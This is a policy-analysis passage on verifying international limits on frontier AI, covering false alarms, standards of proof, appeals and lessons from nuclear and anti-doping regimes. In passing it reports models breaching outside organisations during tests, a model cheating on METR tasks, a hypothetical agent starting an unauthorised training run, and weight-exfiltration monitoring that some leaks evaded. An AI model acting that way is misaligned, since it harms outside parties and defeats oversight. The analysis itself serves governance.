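### Testing models against a threshold

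The same fault in a test can have opposite effects under different rules. A capability limit might forbid the release of any model that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking skill, while a safety standard might require a model to refuse nearly all dangerous requests. If a test marks good answers as wrong, a capable model looks weaker and a violation of the capability limit goes unnoticed, but a safe model fails the safety standard.

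Tests and automatic graders sometimes reject correct answers. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The share in the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic graders used in training, cites one that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The same grader accepted more wrong answers from stronger models, which would make those models look more capable than they were.

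The rule for scoring cheating can matter even more. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In June 2026 its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Under an agreement with a 40-hour limit, the same model could be well within the limit or far over it, and both sides could cite the same experiment. A developer would need to know the scoring rule before it started training.

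A compliant model can also fail a test by chance. Suppose that the safety standard requires a model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests and that Larch's model in fact refuses 96%. In a test of 200 requests, it has an 18% chance of scoring below 95%. In a test of 2,000, the chance falls to about 1%. A larger test is an inexpensive way to reduce this kind of error, but it does not correct a faulty question or a biased grader.

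### Inspectors, insiders and spies

Rules on research are hard to check with machines. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight leading chips for about half of the algorithmic improvements used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He doubts that any method could reliably find every cluster that small. Verification would depend heavily on people: resident inspectors, auditors who read code, whistleblowers, and intelligence agencies.

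These methods would most affect organisations whose lawful work resembles the forbidden kind. Scher proposes classifying them as high-risk for that reason, along with those that have the necessary expertise. An engineer who makes a permitted chatbot run more cheaply may use the same techniques as one secretly improving a forbidden model. Automated code review could flag a new training algorithm, but somebody would still have to decide whether the agreement forbade it, and the agreement might be vague on that point. Odd but honest business decisions can also look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether a company's declared activities make commercial sense, and give the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

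Whistleblowers may misunderstand what they see, particularly if secrecy rules let them see only part of a project. Rewards could encourage them to report doubtful cases. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which Scher offers as a model, pays informants 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It pays only when a case succeeds, so informants gain nothing from a false report that investigators reject, but they would be paid for one that led to a wrongful sanction.

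Interviewers look for inconsistencies, but honest colleagues also remember the same project differently. Lie detectors do not solve this problem. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all staff, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. He suggests that even a weak signal could justify further investigation. That is reasonable if investigators treat the signal only as a lead, because honest people can also be nervous.

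Intelligence reports are harder for an accused developer to answer, because the intelligence agency may refuse to reveal its sources. American officials were confident about what the Yinhe was carrying, but inspectors opened the containers and found that the officials were wrong. An AI developer accused of a secret training run could not clear itself so easily, because there would be no cargo to inspect and a missing log is weak evidence of either guilt or innocence.

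Scher, Baker and colleagues, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue for these human methods, and for counting chips, mainly from precedent and reasoning. The experiments on power and recomputation did not measure how often a witness or a spy would be wrong, so a negotiator could not use them to estimate p_h for an agreement that relied on people.

### When the developer's own agent breaks the rule

Better sensors can't settle whether a company breaks a rule when its AI agent does something the company did not intend. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The incidents went back to April, and a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic itself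 identified the models, so nobody had to work out whose they were, but how a rule should treat such unintended actions remains open.

Whether it is wrongful to sanction a careful developer for what its model does depends on the wording of the agreement, as does a state's responsibility for its companies. If the agreement forbids an outcome, such as any intrusion by a developer's model into an outside system, the sanction is not wrongful, however careful the developer was. The risk of such a sanction still discourages joining, much as the risk of being blamed for somebody else's violation does. But a developer can usually do more to restrain its own model than to stop a rival from stealing its credentials, so liability for outcomes gives it a reason to take precautions.

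If the agreement requires only reasonable care, a finding against a careful developer is wrongful. The panel would have to decide whether a configuration error was careless, and after a serious incident almost any error looks careless. Yet if a careful developer runs 5,000 evaluations a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a configuration error that leaves a real system exposed, it has a 39% chance of at least one such error that year. The panel could also consider the developer's error rate, but only if the developer had kept records of the evaluations that went right.

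A developer's prompt disclosure of its agent's violation could also count as evidence of good faith. Baker and colleagues propose a similar test for whether a government or cloud provider is complicit in a customer's violation. They would treat a failure to report the violation as a sign of complicity, because the host should normally discover it before foreign inspectors do. Such a rule would encourage disclosure only if it reduced the expected penalty for developers that disclose. Under a strict outcome rule with a fixed fine, a developer that found its agent's intrusion before anyone else would save money by keeping quiet.

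An agent could also cause an ordinary verification failure. Suppose Larch tells an agent to improve a customer service model, and the agent starts a large training run without asking anyone. The power meters correctly detect training, and Larch's declaration is false, although Larch believed it. Kimpson includes unintentional errors among the legitimate reasons for an alarm but says they should lead to an investigation, since inspectors cannot tell an accident from a lie from the electrical current.

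### How many alarms would be genuine?

As with sanctions, the share of alarms that are false depends on how many parties cheat. Suppose that 2% of parties cheat in a given period, and that a check detects 90% of cheaters but also wrongly flags 5% of honest parties. Among 1,000 parties, the check would flag 18 of the 20 cheaters and 49 of the 980 honest parties. A panel that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would therefore be wrong in 49 of 67 cases, or about 73% of the time.

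Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are genuine much more than catching extra cheats does. If the check detected every cheat, 29% of alarms would be genuine. If it still detected 90% of cheats but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of honest parties, the share would rise to 79%.

Frontier AI has a handful of developers, not 1,000. With ten developers and one check a year, the original figures imply a false alarm about once every two years and a genuine one about once every five and a half. Inspectors might investigate several honest developers before finding one that cheated, and would have few genuine alarms to learn from. They also would not know how common cheating is. If 20% of developers cheated, about 82% of alarms would be genuine, so inspectors who disagreed about the rate of cheating would draw very different conclusions from the same alarm.

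### Repeated checks

Most proposals involve continuous or frequent monitoring, and every check adds to the risk that an honest developer will face a false alarm. If monthly checks are independent and each has a 5% false alarm rate, the developer has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^12). To bring this down to 5% a year, each check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.43% or less.

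Using several verification methods also raises the chance of a false alarm. Baker and colleagues want redundant layers because one may catch cheating that another misses. But if each of their six layers had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest developer would have a 26% chance of setting off at least one.

When a violation lasts for months, inspectors can lower the false alarm rate by setting each check to react only to strong evidence. Monthly checks that each had a 17.5% chance of detecting a continuing violation would have a 90% chance of catching it within a year, if the checks were independent. This approach would not work for a violation that is over in a week.

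Statisticians have also designed tests for repeated use. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes one that a verifier can apply after every reply from a model. It adds up the evidence so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however long the monitoring lasts. This makes detection slower. Some thieves who leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per word fragment escaped notice for at least 250 replies. The test that Kimpson and colleagues applied to facility power also limits false alarms in this way if their assumptions hold. Inspectors would lose that limit if they restarted the test every morning, because a 0.1% risk each day adds up to about 31% over a year.

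Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A 5% false alarm rate could mean that every honest developer is occasionally flagged by chance, or that one in twenty runs some lawful service that sets off the alarm every time. In the second case, the same 5% of honest developers would be inspected every month and the rest never would. Kimpson's results for prefill look more like the second case, since the hardened classifier flagged all of it. A panel might also find twelve alarms in a row overwhelming, although they would all have the same innocent cause and would be no stronger evidence than a single alarm.

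### From alarm to sanction

Kimpson compares an alarm with an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence, beginning with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. Confirmatory tests and a suitable standard of proof can then rule out many false alarms.

An honest developer's chance of a wrongful sanction (p_h) depends more on how many false alarms the inquiry and panel dismiss than on how many the checks raise. With twelve monthly checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest developer can expect 0.6 false alarms a year. Its chance of a wrongful sanction is about 1.2% a year if the inquiry and panel uphold one in fifty of those alarms, and about 11% if they uphold one in five.

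These figures assume that work continues during the inquiry. If inspectors ordered a one-week shutdown of the data centre after every alarm, an honest developer would lose about four days of work a year on average. Its chance of an undeserved shutdown in any year would be the full 46%.

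## How can wrongful findings be prevented before a sanction is imposed?

An inspectorate can protect honest developers by demanding stronger evidence before it acts, or by collecting better evidence. Both may be called better detection, but demanding stronger evidence lets more cheats escape, while collecting better evidence can reduce both wrongful findings and missed violations.

### Moving the threshold and improving the signal

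In the electricity check described earlier, a data centre's unexplained power use had a standard error of 2%, and a cheat diverted 6% of the electricity to a forbidden run. The table adds a more precise check with a standard error of 1%.

| Unexplained electricity that triggers an alarm | Honest operators flagged (2% error) | Cheats caught (2% error) | Honest operators flagged (1% error) | Cheats caught (1% error) |
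|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 98% | 2.3% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 6.7% | 93% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 4% | 2.3% | 84% | under 0.01% | 98% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 69% | under 0.01% | 84% |

With the cruder check, raising the alarm threshold from 3% to 5% prevents nine in ten false alarms against honest operators, but it also misses a quarter of the cheats that the 3% threshold would catch. Keeping the threshold at 3% and halving the standard error reduces both false alarms and missed cheats.

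Statisticians draw this as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis shows the share of honest parties flagged, and the vertical axis shows the share of cheats caught. Each alarm level is one point on the curve, which runs from the bottom left, where inspectors never raise an alarm, to the top right, where they always do. A worthless test gives a straight diagonal between those corners because it flags honest parties and cheats equally often. A perfect test would reach the top left corner. Changing the alarm level only moves inspectors to another point on the same curve, while a better signal lifts the curve towards the top left.

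Two curves can cross, so one test may be better at a strict alarm level and worse at a loose one. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, avoids this complication with a simple family of curves:

p_h = p_c^α

When α is 1, the test is worthless, and a higher α means a more accurate test. The fine model's illustrative values, 0.50 for p_c and 0.06 for p_h, lie almost exactly on the curve with α = 4, since 0.5⁴ is 0.0625.

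Suppose the inspectors keep this test and lower the alarm level until p_c reaches 0.63. Then p_h rises to 0.16, and the workable penalty range shrinks from 1.03–4.48 to 0.95–1.78. Once p_c passes about 0.73, no penalty works. A better test with α = 6 would also catch 63% of cheats, but p_h would stay at 0.0625 and the range would be 0.79–4.48. Catching more cheats therefore does not by itself show that a new tool is better. The hardened power classifier described earlier caught hidden training that the original missed, but it also flagged every recording of prefill.

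Inspectors can sometimes make a signal more reliable by removing a known source of error. For checks that repeat a developer's computation, Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer record its random seeds and that the verifier rerun whole batches of requests, because some models handle a request differently depending on what else is in the batch. Both sides could also use whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition does not affect the total. Hardware faults would remain, but the studies Baker and colleagues cite found at most about thirty memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, 10,000 chips running for three months would average fewer than one such error in total.

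### Two tests instead of one

Suppose two tests each catch 90% of cheats and wrongly flag 5% of honest developers, and inspectors pursue a case only when both are positive. If the tests err independently, together they catch 81% of cheats (0.9 × 0.9) and wrongly flag 0.25% of honest developers (0.05 × 0.05). In the previous section's example, 2% of 1,000 parties cheated, and one test gave 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Requiring both tests to be positive would give about 16 correct alarms and two or three false ones, reducing the share of alarms that are false from 73% to 13%.

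Inspectors could reach the same 0.25% by making a single test stricter. But if its readings follow bell curves, as in the electricity example, it would catch only about 55% of cheats. The two tests together do better because the second adds new information.

That advantage disappears if the two tests' errors coincide completely. The pair then still catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest developers, so the second test only adds expense. If half of the honest developers that fail one test also fail the other, the pair wrongly flags 2.5%, ten times as many as independent tests would.

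A device that measured traffic between the chips might have cleared Larch, the invented developer whose bulk inference job looked like training. A second power meter would not have helped, because it would have recorded the same steady load. But if Larch's model had been too large for one server, the same inference job would also have produced heavy traffic between chips, and both tests would have wrongly indicated training.

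Inspectors can recover some of the lost detection by setting the screening test to flag more developers. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a screening test that wrongly flags 20% of honest developers catches 98% of cheats. Adding an independent confirmatory test with the original error rates brings detection to 88% and wrongful flags to 1%. One in five honest developers would face the confirmatory test each time, so this works only if that test is quick and cheap.

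### Recounting nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities (IAEA, 2022). States keep accounts of this material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. A mismatch may mean that someone diverted material, but it may also come from a bad measurement or a clerical mistake.

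Baker and colleagues report that the agency commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by taking a new physical inventory of the facility, which is slow and expensive. A new inventory can catch a mistake in the original count, an item inspectors overlooked or a one-off measurement error. It can't correct errors from a badly calibrated instrument if inspectors use the same instrument again, and it won't find material hidden at another site.

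The closest equivalent for AI is a recount of chips, which would clear an operator whose missing chips turned up in an unopened crate. If the chips had gone back to the manufacturer for repair, inspectors would also need the manufacturer's records. But a recount would not have helped Larch, because all its chips were in place and the dispute was about what they had been doing weeks earlier.

### Keeping a second sample

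Anti-doping officials preserve evidence from the time of the test by dividing an athlete's sample into two sealed bottles, A and B. If the A sample is positive, the athlete can ask the laboratory to check the result by analysing the B sample.

Testing the B sample can reveal an error that affected only the A bottle, such as contamination in the laboratory or a mistake in running the test. It can't reveal an error made before officials divided the sample. If somebody put a banned drug in the athlete's drink, both bottles contain it, and if an official wrote down the wrong athlete's name, both bottles may carry that name. If a harmless substance produces a false positive in the A sample, it can also produce one in the B sample.

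*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (2025), a simulation study, assumes that no clean athlete is ever declared positive. It justifies this by the low false-positive rate in accredited laboratories and the availability of B samples, but gives no figure for how often a B sample refutes an A sample. It also acknowledges that even a very small risk of a false positive could affect how fair athletes think the system is.

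An AI inspectorate could keep sealed copies of meter readings, job logs and samples of the computation so that a separate team could check the original analysts' work for mistakes. The job logs might have cleared Larch if they had not been deleted. A second analysis of the same power readings would not have, because the readings were correct and only the inference drawn from them was wrong.

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make such storage less intrusive. Developers could encrypt the data and keep it in their own country, customers could hold their own logs, or the verifier could select a small random sample to preserve. They roughly estimate that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model, so the main obstacle is confidentiality. They also suggest keeping data for only a short time, perhaps days, especially when inspectors find no discrepancies. That protects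 customers, but it can leave an honest developer with no evidence if the inquiry starts late. An agreement could require inspectors to notify the developer of an alarm at once, and the developer to stop deleting relevant records from then on, which might have saved Larch's logs.

Stored evidence also helps to catch cheats. Anti-doping bodies can keep samples for up to ten years and retest them with better methods. According to the simulation study, retesting exposed 61 weightlifters from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics. But each retest could also produce a false alarm. If inspectors retested an honest developer's data once a year for ten years, with an independent 0.25% false alarm rate each time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 2.5%.

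### When the rule is unclear

The two sides in the dispute over OpenAI's safety framework disagreed about what the text required, so more measurements would not have settled it. A clearer rule would have prevented the disagreement. For example, an agreement could define training by the updates to a model's weights and state whether testing a finished model in bulk counts as training. But detailed definitions go out of date, so the agreement would also need somebody with authority to interpret them between revisions.

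Tax authorities in many countries offer advance rulings. A taxpayer describes a planned transaction and the authority states how it will apply the law. The ruling usually binds the authority as long as the description is accurate. An AI inspectorate could do the same for new training methods. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that a panel would later consider a method forbidden, inspectors are certain to notice it, and the penalty is 1.46 on the fine model's scale. The expected loss is 0.29, slightly more than the 0.28 value of honest membership before any sanction. An advance ruling would let the developer either use the method safely or drop it before breaking any rule.

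An advance ruling covers only the facts that the developer describes. If the method changes during the run, the ruling may no longer apply. A cautious official may refuse approval whenever there is doubt, since a wrong approval is more likely to embarrass the agency than a wrong refusal. That would protect developers from sanctions but stop some harmless research. Publishing the rulings without names would help other developers, although the industry is so small that a description of the method could identify the company.

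Self-reporting is useful when a developer discovers a possible past violation. The developer could disclose what happened without admitting guilt and ask the inspectorate to decide whether the rule applied. If the agreement treated every report as a confession, careful developers could cause wrongful findings against themselves.

Where there was a real violation, the discount for reporting it has to be large enough to encourage disclosure but too small to reward deliberate cheating. Suppose a developer learns that its agent has started a forbidden run, and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding out. If the full penalty is 1.46, the expected penalty for staying silent is 0.73, so the developer will report only if the reduced penalty is lower than that. But a deliberate cheat could break the rules, report itself and keep the gain. In the fine model's example, the cheat would receive 0.83 minus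 the reduced penalty, compared with 0.19 for an honest member, so the reduced penalty has to exceed 0.64 to deter cheating. If the developer also had to delete the model and gained nothing from it, that minimum would fall to about 0.29, which would allow a much larger discount.

### Secrecy and delay

Nearly every remedy requires the developer to reveal more. Baker and colleagues would start with automated tests that report only whether the developer complied. If the result was unclear, the tests could report more detail, but even a few thousand characters of output might reveal an algorithm or a little training data. People could then examine the records, beginning with the developer's own employees. As a last resort, the verifier's staff could read the developer's code, which would end confidentiality altogether.

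An honest developer might rather accept a small risk of a wrongful finding than show its code to a rival government. Coe and Vaynman's argument about arms control applies here too, so less intrusive steps should come first. Baker and colleagues cite earlier arms control research that favoured a permanent commission of experts to resolve ambiguities and misunderstandings promptly. Such a commission could clear up a mistyped declaration without seeing any code.

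Delay hurts honest developers and helps cheats. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 90 days and the power meters raise an alarm on day 20. If clarification, a confirmatory test and a panel hearing take 30 days each in turn, the panel decides on day 110, after the model is finished. Faster tests would help, as would running some of them at the same time. Baker and colleagues add that the expense of a focused investigation gives developers a reason to keep good records, but an honest developer would still bear that expense after a false alarm it did nothing to cause.

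### Choosing the standard of proof

After the checks, a panel has to decide how strong the evidence must be. American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, the standard Larch's panel used. Kaplow suggests that proof beyond a reasonable doubt might correspond to a probability of 90% or 95%.

Whether the same evidence meets such a standard depends on how common cheating is. The table shows the probability that an accused developer cheated, based on the tests from the two-stage example.

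| Evidence | If 2% of developers cheat | If 20% of developers cheat |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 27% | 82% |
| Two independent positive tests | 87% | 99% |

Two panels that assumed different rates of cheating could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same positive test. The rate of cheating also depends on how strictly the panel judges, so changing the standard changes the probabilities the panel is trying to estimate.

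Kaplow would choose the standard by its effect on what people do before any case arises. Lowering it deters some harmful acts, but it also discourages lawful acts that resemble them. Suppose that a slightly lower standard deters D more violations and leads honest developers to abandon A more lawful projects. If h is the harm from a violation, g is the gain to the violator and v is the value of a lawful project, the lower standard is worthwhile as long as

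D·(h − g) > A·v

The best standard is the one at which the two sides are equal. In Kaplow's full model, the standard should be lower when the violation does more harm, and higher when there is more lawful activity that could be mistaken for a violation. Finding a breach of a limit on training compute would then require stronger proof at a data centre that does a lot of heavy inference than at one that rarely does any. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2011), a related article, finds that the factors that determine the best standard have almost nothing in common with those behind the more-likely-than-not rule.

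An agreement needs honest developers to join, so the penalty ceiling matters as well as the gap between p_c and p_h. On the α = 4 curve, the gap is largest where p_c is 0.63, and that standard would be best if no lawful activity were at risk. A stricter standard, with a p_c of 0.50, leaves a much wider range of workable penalties.

Kaplow also shows that a stricter standard can increase the number of mistaken sanctions. Suppose that under a weak standard each lawful project has a 10% risk of a wrongful sanction, and developers go ahead with only 20 projects. On average, two are wrongly sanctioned. If a stricter standard cuts the risk to 5% and developers go ahead with 60 projects, the average rises to three. Honest developers are better off, but a regulator that counted only wrongful sanctions would think the reform had failed. The number can also rise when each investigation starts with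 a visible incident such as a hack. Because a stricter standard weakens deterrence, there may be more incidents, and so more investigations in which an innocent developer could be blamed.

A stricter standard need not weaken deterrence if the penalty rises with it. On the α = 4 curve, when p_c is 0.50, a penalty of 1.03 is just enough to deter cheating, and an honest developer's expected loss is 0.064. If a stricter standard lowers p_c to 0.30, the penalty has to rise to 1.54, but the honest developer's expected loss falls to 0.012. Kaplow uses this reasoning to argue for high sanctions combined with strong proof. The reasoning assumes that people care only about average outcomes and that sanctions just transfer money. It may fail when a sanction destroys something of value, such as an order to leave a data centre idle.

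Kaplow's approach is hard to apply to AI mainly because nobody has measured how many violations a lower standard would deter or how many lawful projects it would lead developers to abandon. Negotiators can use the approach to identify what they need to estimate, but they can't yet get a number from it.

### If the panel can't bind itself

Kaplow assumes that the government sets the standard in advance and keeps to it. *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring* (Kirstein 2009) drops that assumption. In its model, an enforcer sees an imperfect test result and then decides whether to punish the athlete. The enforcer gains G from punishing a doper and loses L from punishing a clean athlete.

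The model has three equilibria, outcomes in which neither side would do better by changing only its own behaviour. The figures below assume that the test catches 90% of dopers and wrongly flags 5% of clean athletes, and that G and L are equal.

| Equilibrium | Whom the enforcer punishes | Chance that the athlete complies |
|---|---|---|
| Tyrannic | Everyone, whatever the test result | 0% |
| Draconian | Everyone who tests positive and some who test negative | 9.5% |
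| Lenient | Some of those who test positive | 95% |

Compliance is highest in the lenient equilibrium because a clean athlete who passes the test is safe. If d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, the chance of compliance there is

d·G / (d·G + f·L)

With the values above, this is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. It can't reach 100% unless the test never flags a clean athlete.

This supports lenient enforcement less than it first appears to. Kirstein recommends that sports bodies encourage the lenient equilibrium but leaves open how to do so. In that equilibrium, an enforcer who minds wrongful sanctions more gets less compliance. If L were five times G, the chance of compliance would fall to 78%, because the enforcer would hesitate to punish until doping became more common. Better tests can also reduce compliance in the draconian equilibrium. Halving the share of dopers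 the test misses, from 10% to 5%, would lower the chance of compliance from 9.5% to 5%.

The model gives a stronger argument for fixing the standard of proof in the agreement itself. If the agreement required a sanction after two independent positive tests and forbade one otherwise, a panel could neither dismiss that evidence out of trust in the members nor punish a member on suspicion without it. The fine model would then apply, and full compliance would be possible. The panel would still need some discretion for cases such as Larch's, where both tests might be wrong for the same reason.

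### How many votes should a finding need?

Under a treaty, a council of states might vote on whether a violation occurred. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies a similar decision, in which four allies that share weapons must decide whether to retaliate for an attack. With a low voting threshold, the allies are more likely to retaliate after a real attack, but also more likely to retaliate after an accident or against the wrong country.

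The table applies his formula to two of his cases, one in which the members judge well and one in which they judge badly. Each member has one vote.

| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack, good judgement | Mistaken retaliation, good judgement | Retaliation after a real attack, poor judgement | Mistaken retaliation, poor judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | over 99.9% | 19% | 97% | 59% |
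| 2 of 4 | 99% | 1.4% | 82% | 18% |
| 3 of 4 | 89% | 0.05% | 48% | 2.7% |
| 4 of 4 | 52% | under 0.001% | 13% | 0.2% |

Good judges vote to retaliate after 85% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms, while poor judges do so after 60% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms. Across 13 such cases, with four equally weighted votes and two needed to act, the coalition retaliated after about 92% of attacks and by mistake about 12% of the time. Aambø calls this majority rule, although his own definition would require three of the four votes.

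He also tried giving some members' votes more weight. This helped when those members had the best information, but equal votes did slightly better on average because they did not require knowing who the best-informed members were. Letting a single country decide did worst.

Aambø picks the threshold with the largest gap between correct and mistaken retaliation, which treats the two errors as equally important. Three votes might be better for a treaty that has to attract honest members. With good judges, requiring three votes instead of two lowers the rate of mistakes from 1.4% to 0.05%, but correct findings also fall from 99% to 89%. With poor judges, more than half of the real violations would go unpunished, so better evidence would help more than a different voting rule.

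These figures also depend on the members judging independently and voting honestly, and Aambø acknowledges that real allies share intelligence and influence each other. If all four relied on the same faulty report, their four votes would be no more reliable than one. The American officials who were sure that the Yinhe carried chemicals would have gained little from asking allies who had seen only American evidence. States may also vote to protect a friend or harm a rival, and changing the number of votes required would not make those votes reflect the evidence.

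### Acting before the proof is in

The hardest objection to a high standard of proof is that waiting for strong evidence seems reckless if a secret training run could lead to a disaster that killed millions of people. Kaplow's model supports this objection, because as the harm grows without limit, the best standard falls to its minimum and almost any evidence justifies a sanction.

That conclusion assumes that the harm does not depend on how many honest members stay, but it does if developers that leave go on building dangerous systems. Kaplow mentions a similar possibility in a footnote, that people discouraged from lawful acts may switch to harmful ones, but he expects it to change his general results only modestly. The effect could be larger here. On the α = 4 curve, no penalty works once inspectors lower their standard enough to catch more than about 73% of cheats. Greater potential harm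 makes losing honest members worse, so it does not justify lowering the standard beyond that point.

Weak evidence may be enough to justify an interim halt to a suspicious run while inspectors investigate, but not to justify punishing the developer. If a one-week halt costs the developer $20 million and would prevent $20 billion of harm in the event of a real violation, it is worth ordering when the chance of a violation is above 1 in 1,000. A fine or a six-month ban would do little more to stop the run, so it can wait for stronger evidence.

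A halt still hurts an honest developer. In the previous section's example of monthly checks and one-week halts, the developer lost about four days of work a year. If the halt instead lasted one day while inspectors ran an independent confirmatory test, and continued for the rest of the week only if that test was also positive, the expected loss would fall to about 0.8 days a year. The agreement could also limit the halt to the suspicious chips, require stronger evidence for each extension and compensate developers who are cleared.

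Without such limits, the catastrophic risk argument could justify an indefinite halt. If the feared harm is large enough, even a rumour can make the expected harm outweigh the burden of a halt, and inspectors can never rule out a violation completely. Negotiators would have to decide in advance how much doubt to accept. Otherwise, membership would not protect a member that a rival chose to accuse.

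Baker and colleagues also mention imposing a partial penalty when evidence is ambiguous, to deter a party from committing a serious violation through several doubtful steps. Inspectors could deter this with less risk to honest developers by considering the incidents together and punishing only if the combined evidence met the full standard. They would first have to check that the incidents did not share an innocent cause.

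An interim measure such as halting a data centre comes too late if the training run has finished and the developer has copied the model elsewhere. Lowering the standard of proof for punishment would not recover the model, but an earlier alarm might have prevented the loss.

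## What can an appeal correct, and what does it cost?

Even a careful panel will sometimes sanction an honest developer. An appeal gives that developer a second hearing, but it costs money, takes time and gives cheats another chance to escape sanctions. Larch recovered its $50 million on appeal, but by then it had served four months of a six-month ban.

### Why the accused should start the review

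An inspectorate can reduce wrongful sanctions by taking more care over every first decision or by reviewing some of those decisions on appeal. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals can cost less because the parties have information about mistakes that the tribunal lacks. A developer usually knows whether it carried out the forbidden run. If only wrongly sanctioned developers appeal, the appeal board spends its time on sanctions that need correcting. This also explains why legal systems let the losing party start an appeal instead of having the higher tribunal choose which decisions to reopen.

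Suppose an inspectorate imposes 20 sanctions, four of them wrongful. Taking more care over all 20 cases at the start would cost an extra $1 million per case and prevent two of the wrongful sanctions, or $10 million per mistake. An appeal costs $2 million and overturns a wrongful sanction 60% of the time. If only the four innocent developers appeal, they correct 2.4 mistakes on average for $8 million, or about $3.3 million per mistake. If all 20 developers appeal, each correction costs about $16.7 million, and more care at the start would be cheaper. The two methods cost the same per mistake at 12 appeals, so if all four innocent developers appeal, appeals are cheaper when fewer than half of the 16 guilty developers also appeal.

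Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”*, gives the condition under which only the innocent appeal. In slightly different notation, let R_w be the average value of an appeal to a wrongly sanctioned party, R_g its value to a rightly sanctioned one, and c the cost of appealing. The condition is

R_w > c > R_g

A fee can restore the condition if appealing is so cheap that everybody does it, and a subsidy can restore it if appealing is so expensive that nobody does.

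If the penalty in the fine model is 1.46, and a board overturns 60% of wrongful sanctions and 10% of correct ones, an appeal is worth 0.876 to an honest developer and 0.146 to a cheat. Both will appeal if appealing costs 0.05. Adding a fee of 0.10 would raise the cost to 0.15, which would deter the cheat but not the honest developer. If the board refunded the fee after a successful appeal, the fee would have to be slightly higher, at 0.11, but honest developers would forfeit it only 40% of the time, so it would cost them an average of 0.044.

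### When the guilty appeal too

If the sanction does not apply until the board decides, a cheat could appeal to gain months in which to finish a forbidden training run. An honest developer also benefits from the delay, so a higher fee can still deter cheats without deterring honest developers, unless the delay is worth much more to a cheat. In the example, this works only if the delay is worth less than 0.73 more to a cheat than to an honest developer (0.876 minus 0.146). If the difference were 0.80, any fee high enough to deter cheats would also deter honest developers.

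Developers also have to know whether they are innocent. When a rule is unclear, compliant and non-compliant developers may both sincerely believe they kept it. A company whose agent started a training run without permission may appeal in good faith against a correct finding. A small laboratory that knows it is innocent may still be unable to pay for an appeal, particularly if the sanction has cut off its income.

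In *A Comment on “The Appeals Process”* (1995), Edward Schwartz argued that if only innocent parties appeal, the appeal itself proves innocence. A judge who reasoned this way would overturn every decision without reviewing the case, and guilty parties would then appeal too. Shavell replied that appeal judges decide on what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. The teachers of civil procedure he consulted agreed that a judge who cited the appeal as a reason would be acting improperly and might be committing a reversible error. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule and also forbid the panel to treat a failure to appeal as an admission of guilt.

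### How an appeal changes the workable range

Let r_h be the share of wrongful sanctions that the board overturns and r_c the share of correct ones. Let s be the part of the loss that a developer suffers before the board decides and never recovers. The two probabilities in the fine model then become

p_h·[1 − r_h·(1 − s)] and p_c·[1 − r_c·(1 − s)]

The table uses the model's illustrative values, with r_h at 60% and r_c at 10%, and assumes that everybody appeals at no cost.

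| | p_h | p_c | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 0.060 | 0.500 | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Appeal, nothing lost before reversal | 0.024 | 0.450 | 1.06 | 11.67 |
| Appeal, half the loss suffered before reversal | 0.042 | 0.475 | 1.04 | 6.67 |

A prompt appeal more than doubles the largest penalty that honest developers will accept and barely raises the smallest penalty that deters cheats. With a penalty of 1.46, the appeal raises the value of honest membership from 0.192 to 0.245. The share of frontier capacity that must already be in the agreement before an honest developer will join falls from 36% to 29%.

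Appeals also let an agreement work with a less accurate panel. Without appeals, no penalty works in this example once the rate of wrongful sanctions, p_h, exceeds 0.19. With a prompt appeal, the panel's own rate could reach 0.43. If developers suffer half the loss from a wrongful sanction before it is reversed, that limit falls to 0.26.

Appeals need not weaken deterrence, because the floor depends on the gap between p_c and p_h, and appeals lower both. If the board overturned 7.2% of correct sanctions instead of 10%, the gap would stay at 0.44 and the floor at 1.02. A board that was better still at telling correct sanctions from wrongful ones would lower the floor.

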